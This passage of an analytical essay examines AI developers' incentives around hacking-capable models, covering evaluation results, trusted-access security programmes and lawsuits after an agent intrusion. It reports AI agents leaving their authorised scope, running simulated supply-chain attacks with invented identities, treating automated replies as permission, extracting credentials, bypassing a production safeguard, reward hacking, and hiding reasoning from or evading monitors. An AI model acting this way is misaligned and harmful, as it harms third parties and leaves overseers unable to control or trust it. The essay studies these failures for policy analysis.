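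Developers also have some incentive to stop training from rewarding shortcuts. Customers want software that works, not software that only passes its tests, and inflated scores lead a developer to misjudge its own models. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. This incentive is weakest when customers accept what the shortcut produces and the damage falls on someone else, or when fixing the problem delays a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, partly to strengthen its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends.

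### Evidence that skill and propensity can come apart

Better hacking skill does not always bring more intrusions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI security model from November, scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, against 32.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer model also committed fewer violations on ExploitGym Honeypot, which tests whether a model will attack a service outside its scope. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-6 Cyber violated its scope in 0.07 percent of tests and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51 percent, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations.

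OpenAI had reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it released in September. For an earlier honeypot test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a figure of 48 percent for Sol from OpenAI's launch announcement, perhaps from another version of the test.

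OpenAI attributes the improvement in Astra's alignment to several changes, including more careful and consistent grading during RL. One would expect this if careless grading had helped cause the problem. Another clue is that the internal model which broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems on July 19 belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes much of a model's behaviour.

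Developers can also restrain a model without retraining it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions of its commercial coding product had a large effect, as described earlier. The product also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they are carried out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt tested. But the evaluations in which the attack took place lacked these protections, so their success in products is little evidence of the risk during training and testing unless developers use them there too.

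The honeypot scores should be discounted somewhat. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing a CyberScoop report, says that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face attack. A model trained on such a scenario may do very well on a similar test without having learned to stay within scope in general.

A low violation rate can still produce violations when many agents are running. In July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents at work. If 20,000 agents each faced the honeypot once, a violation rate of 0.07 percent would mean about 14 violations. A single agent that found working credentials could also pass them to hundreds of others.

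### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI got a far less reassuring result with a different kind of temptation. It tested Astra before release, with the model's classifiers switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at a security challenge. Astra also appeared to have internet access, but other AI models were simulating the results of its actions, so it could not reach any real system.

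Astra often responded with a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target by tampering with software that other people use. It wrote malicious contributions to simulated open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

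This reverses the order of the two models in OpenAI's honeypot test, where only Sol strayed. Skill may explain part of the difference, because a weaker model with the same inclinations would complete fewer attacks. But skill can't explain all of it, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The other likely explanation is that OpenAI had corrected the behaviour it saw in July more thoroughly than the general tendency behind it.

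Explicit limits in the instructions made the behaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it. In an earlier round of AISI's testing, which Gooding cites from OpenAI's system card for Astra, the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet use and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. This supports Anthropic's view that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented its own incidents. But AISI still saw occasional complete attacks after rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra's stated justifications were that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it.

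Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply had probably come from a machine. Asking is an improvement, but it protects a third party only if a person answers, and a developer running thousands of agents at once has an obvious reason to automate the answers.

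### When the model suspects a test

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, since a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. If Astra attacked because it believed nobody could get hurt, the 29.2 percent figure overstates the danger. The 99.93 percent figure overstates GPT-6 Cyber's reliability if that model stayed in scope because it recognised a honeypot.

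Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI shares this concern and tries to make its tests resemble real conditions, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's but more signs of evaluation awareness, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

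Behaviour on real systems would be better evidence, and a little is available. In July, AISI ran seven models on the live internet, and agents took unsanctioned action 19 times in 122 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of these actions. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a malicious change into a real open-source project, whose owner rejected it. Willison quotes AISI as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. OpenAI notes that the agents had received no explicit rules on how they could use the internet. The runs show that this behaviour is not confined to simulations, but they took place before Astra's release and can't show whether OpenAI's later training would have helped.

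OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks comes closest to ordinary use. Reviewers flagged 34 of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read workplace messages, and in another it altered a script to bypass a production safeguard. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The lower total is encouraging, but everyday programming probably contains fewer hopeless tasks than ExploitGym, and those tasks caused the trouble in July.

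Much of this evidence depends on reading what models write as they reason. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to try. A future review of training runs might therefore find less cheating even if models cheated just as often.

The first premise looks right about what happens when a developer trains for persistence without taking enough care over its tasks and graders, but it is wrong if it means that capable models must intrude. A developer can reduce *h*, the expected harm to third parties in the earlier inequality, by paying for better training and supervision, but this works most reliably for failures it already knows about. AISI drew on past incidents to design its simulation, and it describes detecting failures not seen in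 any earlier model as an urgent and open problem.

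## What developers gain from models that can attack

Anthropic and OpenAI began offering models with strong hacking skills to selected organisations in April 2026. This broadly confirms the second premise, that the skills behind intrusions earn developers money and standing. It is harder to say which gains matter, because different gains give developers reasons to do different things. For example, income from programming tools gives developers a reason to train a skilled model, but no reason to remove the safeguards that stop customers from hacking with it.

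### From Project Glasswing to GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on April 7 it opened the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, including by penetration testing. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote.

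In June Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 partners (Tomolia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. In October it moved the partners into a verification programme with three levels of access.

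Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model that costs vetted customers $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more widely with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetted customers use it with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI also released its first security model in April, and in May it launched Daybreak, a trusted-access programme that gives vetted customers models with fewer cyber restrictions. VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* lists two special access levels at launch: GPT-5.5 for verified defenders doing work such as analysing malicious software, and a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber could check that a planned attack worked by launching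 a simulated one against the system being studied.

In June, OpenAI let security vendors use the less restricted GPT-5.5 in products and services for their customers. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used its cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

OpenAI's next release came on August 10, three weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two access tiers for approved individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to find and exploit vulnerabilities and to refuse less.

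Sol completed 1.5 percent of OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests with the filters on and 2.0 percent with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol's training still led it to refuse the requests. The announcement gave no price.

OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber, built from GPT-6 Astra, on November 5. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a select group of Red customers got it first and their requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI rates the model Critical, its highest level of cyber risk. ETV Bharat reports that in one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

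OpenAI is also offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to its *Daybreak* page.

### Security sales and the larger business behind them

Outsiders cannot tell how much these products earn. Anthropic gave no revenue figure when it announced Glasswing, and OpenAI gave none when it introduced Blue and Red. The press coverage of GPT-6 Cyber cited here does not include one either.

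The market for AI cybersecurity is large. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's $25.9 billion (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). That figure covers the whole market and doesn't show the AI developers' share. Shao describes security as an important way for OpenAI to gain more business customers. The company released four cyber models during the year and hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Google is also competing and offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

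The free credits don't clearly show whether developers want to win customers or help secure software, and they could easily want both. The credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, and a bank that builds its security work around a subsidised model may pay for it later. But an OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company was devoting significant computing power to repairing open-source software for free, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch.

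General programming skill is probably worth far more to developers than security sales, although no published figure separates the two. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. In Anthropic's later results, three models ranked in the same order on programming and hacking benchmarks. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 32.4, 45.5 and 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark. Without their cyber safeguards, they scored 61.7, 67.6 and 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark. Results from three models at one company can't prove that one skill produces the other, since newer models tend to be better at most things, but a developer would struggle to improve programming skill while holding back hacking skill.

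Specialised training adds less attack skill than the product names suggest. Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on two of the tests in OpenAI's August announcement. The security firm Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps. If OpenAI closed Daybreak, it would lose those sales, but most of the attack skill would remain in the models it sells to everyone else.

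The largest gain explains why developers train these models, and security sales explain why they remove restrictions for some customers. Neither gain requires an agent to leave its authorised scope. A penetration-testing agent that enters a third party's network is a liability to the customer, so developers have a commercial reason to fix at least this failure.

### Governments, benchmarks and open-weight rivals

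Developers' business with governments is easier to document than to value in money. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners included some US government agencies, according to RTTNews (2026). By June, OpenAI had announced partnerships with EU institutions and seven countries, including Australia, France and Japan, but a partnership does not necessarily involve payment.

Government goodwill may matter more than the contracts. Earlier in the year the US Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the label was on hold when Glasswing began, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted. Export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A company in that position has good reason to show officials that its models protect the country. In announcing Glasswing,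 Anthropic argued that AI's new cyber capabilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in the technology. That argument serves an American developer's interests, though many people sincerely believe it.

Developers use attack scores as advertising. On an August product page, OpenAI told potential customers that Sol had completed a 32-step attack simulation in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 lists the model's 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench beside 61 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, with a note that each developer's score comes from different tasks. That difference makes the comparison nearly worthless as a measurement, but it can still make Mythos 5.2 look stronger to customers.

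This gives developers a reason to run hard attack tests and give their models a long time to complete them, as OpenAI was doing in July. Developers also need such tests for safety, so counting the tests isn't enough to tell which motive they have.

Some people even called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, rejects this because OpenAI lost control of its models and took days to notice, and law enforcement became involved. The column takes more seriously the idea that OpenAI could present the failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage. That seems right, because the small benefit a developer can get from describing an intrusion as impressive doesn't give it a reason to want one.

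The fifth gain is a lead over open-weight models. When leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack, the company turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer. Partly out of frustration over these refusals, Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Refusals therefore lose closed developers both customers and goodwill. The Vanguard USA relays complaints from some researchers that even the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This gain gives developers the most direct reason to loosen restrictions, because customers can compare what models refuse to do.

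### The case for teaching models to attack

Developers would object that this account treats attack skill as something they sell, when its main purpose is to prevent attacks. They have a good case, because fixing a flaw before criminals use it requires finding it first, and defenders need the same skill to find it as criminals do.

The most striking flaws that models have found were in old, well-tested software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The developers of both have since released fixes.

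The Firefox results are probably the best evidence because they don't rely only on the AI developer's word. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security, said the model found them after several generations of frontier models had already helped harden the code. His statement is a testimonial from an OpenAI launch, but Mozilla has little reason to exaggerate the number of serious flaws in its own browser.

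The Linux campaign shows why defenders might want working attacks and not just a list of suspected bugs. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and its kernel controls access to a machine's resources. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) describes a system that found 2,308 suspected vulnerabilities, reproduced 1,724 of them, and developed attacks that gave full control of the machine through 948. Trying to reproduce the bugs removed 584 reports that might have wasted maintainers' time, and developing the attacks showed which flaws were urgent.

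The campaign was also cheap, costing $1,213,430 in computing, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Leon, in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do*, compares this with prizes of $20,000 to $70,000 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since a prize is not the cost of finding a flaw and OpenAI's figure leaves out its researchers' time. Still, an attacker with an equally good model could presumably work about as cheaply, which makes the defensive work more urgent and any theft of the model more dangerous.

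Developers can use a model's attack skill to make intrusions by AI agents less likely, which benefits third parties more clearly than most uses of a hacking model. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to attack its own systems under controlled conditions. The agents escaped from isolated virtual machines onto the host computers, and the company used the results to patch software and tighten network restrictions.

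Filters blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators while they were trying to contain a real attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Daybreak Blue fixes this problem. But the investigators mainly needed help reading records of what the attackers had done. Their experience strongly supports relaxing filters on investigative work, as Blue does, but gives much weaker support for selling a model that has learned to build new attacks.

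Zhuo and colleagues make the most general case. They argue that safety training and filters will not stop criminals for long, because a determined attacker can run an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing. Restricting the leading commercial models would therefore mostly restrict defenders.

The paper acknowledges that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable agents, but argues that cheap, imperfect tools such as phishing kits spread anyway. It also acknowledges that AI progress may stall, but considers it too risky to plan security around a slowdown that might not come.

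Zhuo and colleagues propose that developers measure the attack skill of each version of a model, use it to assign the version to a release tier, and keep attacking agents inside audited practice ranges with isolated networks and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Developers would turn the agents' findings into patches, tests and training material for separate defensive agents that cannot attack. They would release only the defensive agents, rather than sell the attacking ones to qualified customers.

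Daybreak Red and the Mythos programme go well beyond this. Both give customers models that can attack, and OpenAI names penetration tests of production systems as work that Sol refuses and GPT-5.6-Cyber is meant to help with. OpenAI advises customers to use isolated environments and define the authorised scope, but enforcement depends largely on the customer. One reason to allow such tests, which the paper does not give, is that a company can't learn everything about its live network from a practice range.

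### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. OpenAI acknowledged this in June when it started a programme to help open-source maintainers. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) said that many maintainers already had more reports to sort through with the same limited time and money.

OpenAI's own totals suggest that repairs are lagging. Its Daybreak page lists 1,885 issues across 65 open-source projects, 661 patches, and 458 patches that maintainers have accepted, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. The gap may be smaller than that ratio suggests, since some issues will turn out to be harmless and one patch may fix several. Maintainers had accepted more than two thirds of the patches, so producing and checking good patches seems to limit repairs at least as much as persuading maintainers to use them.

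OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings from the Linux campaign to maintainers, with proposed patches, by the time it launched GPT-6 Cyber. Even if all 304 were among the 948 flaws with working attacks, about two thirds of those 948 had not yet been disclosed. CyberScoop reported, according to The Vanguard USA, that the owners had received all the findings and patched the flaws, but this doesn't fit OpenAI's figures or its plan to send the remaining reports in stages.

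Sending the reports in stages is sensible, because maintainers can't use a thousand at once. In the meantime, OpenAI holds a collection of working attacks on software that much of the world depends on, and its own agents had taken over parts of its internal systems that summer. A theft of the collection would make Linux less secure, even though the search itself didn't, since the flaws already existed.

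### What vetting can and cannot check

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign were able to use Claude partly because they only had to tell it they were legitimate testers. Vetting addresses this fairly directly, because the developer checks who a customer is before the conversation starts. OpenAI requires identity verification and legal attestations for Daybreak and monitors how members use it. From September 1 it also required individual members to have hardware security keys, small physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

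These checks become harder to rely on as programmes grow. Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking access to an attacker. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5 percent with 50 members and about 86 percent with 2,000. A developer may notice a leak and close the account before much happens, but a programme for thousands can't rely on every member being careful. When vendors build the models into their own services, the developer also depends on how well those vendors check their customers.

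IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* quotes OpenAI as saying it sees "more attempts" to use its models to cause harm. These attempts confirm the demand but don't show how well vetting works, because they may have come from ordinary, unvetted accounts.

Vetting customers does even less to prevent agents from leaving their scope on their own. An honest customer can give an agent a lawful task and still have it attack a neighbouring system. When OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. That model later strayed far more often than GPT-6 Cyber in the honeypot test. Training and containment matter much more for this risk than the customer's identity.

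### Whether defence justifies the pace

Even if defenders need models that can attack, that doesn't mean developers should improve this ability as fast as they can. The usual argument for speed is that attackers will soon have such models too. The trade publication IDM quotes Anthropic as warning that cheap models with powerful cyber capabilities "are around the corner", and OpenAI writes of a narrowing window.

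Defenders are ready in time if they can find and repair the flaws that a model with a given level of skill can exploit by the time attackers get such a model. If attackers will reach that level on a fixed date whatever the leading developers do, giving defenders the model three months earlier gives them three more months to find and repair those flaws.

But the leading developers may also make *A* earlier. Attackers can steal access, copy published methods, or train their own models on the outputs of better ones (distillation). UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI says it has seen more misuse attempts, including by groups that want to distill its models. Suppose attackers always follow defenders after a delay *L*, so that *A* = *D* + *L*. Defenders are then ready only if *T* is no longer than *L*, whatever *D* is, so training the model sooner doesn't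 help them. They would benefit from faster repairs, which shorten *T*, or from tighter access, which lengthens *L*.

The truth is probably in between, since open-weight developers make their own progress and also learn from the leaders. The argument for speed is strongest if that independent progress is fast and repairs are quick. So far repairs look slow. GPT-5.6 Sol had developed attacks for 166 Linux flaws in July, and about four months later GPT-6 Cyber developed attacks for 948 with the same testing system. The newer model found real problems that the older one had missed, but they added to a backlog that maintainers were already struggling to clear.

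The August release of GPT-5.6-Cyber is a smaller and clearer test of the same argument. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that it came days after OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking abilities, while the company was still investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing its system card, which sets out the model's safety tests. The hardware keys were due three weeks later and improved monitoring "in the coming weeks". OpenAI said it was prioritising alignment training for upcoming releases.

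OpenAI could have opened Blue at once, which would have helped investigators in Hugging Face's position, and kept Red closed until the safeguards were ready. It could also have kept using GPT-5.6-Cyber itself to find flaws, as it had when the model found a serious Chrome vulnerability that Google then fixed. A few weeks' delay would have left some outside researchers without a better tool during that time, and perhaps lost OpenAI some customers. The tool's value for defense is a reason to give it to those researchers eventually, but it doesn't justify releasing it before the safeguards were in place.

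## What an intrusion costs the developer in law, money and reputation

The third premise is that a developer pays for only part of the harm when its model breaks into someone else's systems. The record on legal costs so far supports this. By December 2026, California and a small non-profit had sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks, but no penalty or settlement over an intrusion had become public. Lost reputation could hurt a developer far more than legal costs, but it is much harder to measure.

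### The developer's sum and everyone's sum

The earlier inequality is easier to apply if it separates the chance of an intrusion from the harm it would cause. Let *G* be what the developer gains by continuing with a model, including the benefit of not falling behind rivals, *p* the chance of an intrusion, and *H* the harm if one happens. As before, *s* is the developer's share of that harm. A developer that cares only about money continues if *G* > *p* × *s* × *H*. Society as a whole, including the developer, would want it to continue only if *G* > *p* × *H*.

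In a hypothetical example, a training run is worth $200 million to the developer and has a 10 percent chance of leading to an intrusion that does $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the run leaves society as a whole, including the developer, $300 million worse off on average. But the developer expects to pay only 5 percent of any damage, an expected cost of $25 million, so it continues the run for an expected gain of $175 million. It would stop only if its share rose above 40 percent, because $200 million is 40 percent of $500 million.

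The result depends heavily on *H*. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping the run would be in everyone's combined interest only if the damage exceeded $2 billion, and no public evidence suggests that any intrusion in 2026 cost close to that much. The case for stopping therefore depends on the possibility of a much worse intrusion than those so far.

The public may also gain from the model. Suppose the run leads to software repairs worth $400 million to other people. The total gain is then $600 million, which is more than the expected harm, so the run should go ahead, as the developer wants.

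The developer's interests and the public's still conflict over how carefully to train and deploy these models. Suppose better containment would cost $50 million and halve the chance of an intrusion. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the developer only $12.5 million, so a developer that looked only at its own costs would not pay for it. This seems more realistic than a choice between stopping and continuing. However large the models' defensive value, the developer would still have a reason to skimp on precautions.

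### Why the developer's share may be low

The share *s* is the chance that someone traces the intrusion to the developer, multiplied by the chance that a court or regulator then makes the developer pay and by the fraction of the harm that the payment covers. If these are 50, 20 and 50 percent (again invented), *s* is 5 percent, as in the example. Perfect tracing alone would raise it only to 10 percent. Even with perfect tracing and full compensation, the chance of having to pay would need to more than double from 20 percent before the developer stopped.

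Tracing is hard without the developer's help, as Hugging Face found.

A victim who knows which developer was responsible still has to show that the developer acted unlawfully. The main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove, and a negligence claim requires a standard of care, which has not been settled for containing AI agents. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but when several developers have similar failures, each failure looks more normal. American courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and an intrusion usually causes no physical damage.

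Some victims may choose not to sue. Hugging Face, whose customers include OpenAI, has not joined the non-profit's lawsuit. Individual users whose data the agents copied may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Other losses fall on people whom no agent has attacked. In November, the messaging service Signal blocked screenshots of its app to make it harder for AI agents on phones to extract private messages, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta's agent Muse had read an employee's Signal messages, without permission according to the employee. Meta calls such cases isolated incidents. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, admits that the block is incomplete, since agents may find the same messages elsewhere on a phone. Signal pays for the engineering and its users lose a feature, and neither is likely to recover anything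 from an AI developer.

### Harm larger than the company

A developer that loses in court can pay no more than its assets. If its assets are *A* and the harm *H* is larger, the share of the harm it pays, *s*, cannot exceed *A*/*H*. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem" and showed that companies in this position have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities.

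Anthropic's finances show roughly when this matters. The company published them on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company has $131 billion on hand. It could easily pay for $5 billion of damage, so a lack of assets doesn't explain the low *s* in the example. But if an intrusion did $1 trillion of damage, that money would cover only about 13 percent. The company's business is also worth a great deal, though much of that value might disappear if it caused a catastrophe.

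Once the harm exceeds a developer's assets, the developer also loses the financial reason to limit further harm. If damage of either $500 billion or $1 trillion would bankrupt it, the developer would save nothing by taking a precaution that reduced the damage from the larger amount to the smaller, even though the precaution would save other people $500 billion.

Insurance with premiums that reflect the risk would make the developer pay for that risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens, and would give the insurer a reason to demand better monitoring. But Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that insurers have never had to write policies for AI-related risks. Shavell's analysis suggests that a company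 that could never pay for the worst outcomes also has little reason to insure against them, because most of the premium would protect other people.

Anthropic's warning is about catastrophes, but insurers could presumably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If they did, their premiums would reflect the risk. A developer whose premiums rose after each loss of control would have a reason to prevent even incidents that never reached court.

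### The demands for information

Much of the official response to the intrusions has consisted of questions. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states calling for greater transparency from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The coalition regards the Hugging Face attack as a failure to test and deploy AI responsibly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the experimental model as one OpenAI had released. The error matters because rules about products may not cover a model that stays inside the company.

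Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman asking about the breach. A hearing in Australia has covered the attacks on government websites there. Such inquiries embarrass a developer and add to its legal fees, but they can't make it compensate anyone.

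The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has more power. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on October 15 that the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS and that its investigation began in the summer. Axios had earlier reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it is not purely a consequence of that attack.

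The FTC deals with harm to consumers, which is an awkward fit for intrusions. Hugging Face, for example, was not harmed as a user of ChatGPT. The agency could more easily argue that a developer deceived its own customers about how safely it tests its models, and California has made a version of that argument in court.

### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

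LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI, including the agents it builds, from accessing computer systems without authorisation. Such access can already be illegal, but an order would let the court punish OpenAI if another agent did this and the company had not done enough to comply. LASST isn't seeking damages, so winning would not directly raise the share of the harm that OpenAI pays for.

The suit has at least two weak points. LASST was not a victim of the attack, and claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with it. The suit also relies on California's anti-hacking law, which mainly covers people who knowingly access computers, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. A newer California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own, but it doesn't seem to prevent the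 company from arguing that its staff didn't know.

Schneier told the Daily Caller News Foundation that whoever releases an AI agent should be responsible for what it does, as a dog's owner is for a bite. In California, a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite however careful the owner was, which is called strict liability. The same rule for AI agents would remove the need to prove intent or negligence. In the invented breakdown above, *s* would rise from 5 to 25 percent if the developer were certain to have to pay, but that would still not be enough to stop the developer.

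Strict liability can also deter too much. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the damage, it would stop, because its expected cost of $500 million would exceed its own gain of $200 million. But if the run also produced $400 million of benefits for other people, the total benefit would be $600 million, and stopping would be a mistake. Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes works well only if it also receives close to the full value of the benefits it creates.

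California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. He blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

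Bonta claims, among other things, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. The state can bring this claim without first finding a victim willing to sue, which avoids one of the main reasons *s* is low. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, the California Attorney General comes close to stating the third premise by objecting to the public having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

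These are still allegations, and at least one looks inaccurate. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised an alarm a day before the two companies exchanged information. OpenAI had also known about the breach of its internal server since early July, which weakens its defence more than Bonta's version does.

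OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes him as saying that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that other developers do have the problem, but that supports suing them too more than it supports dropping the suit against OpenAI.

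### What California could win

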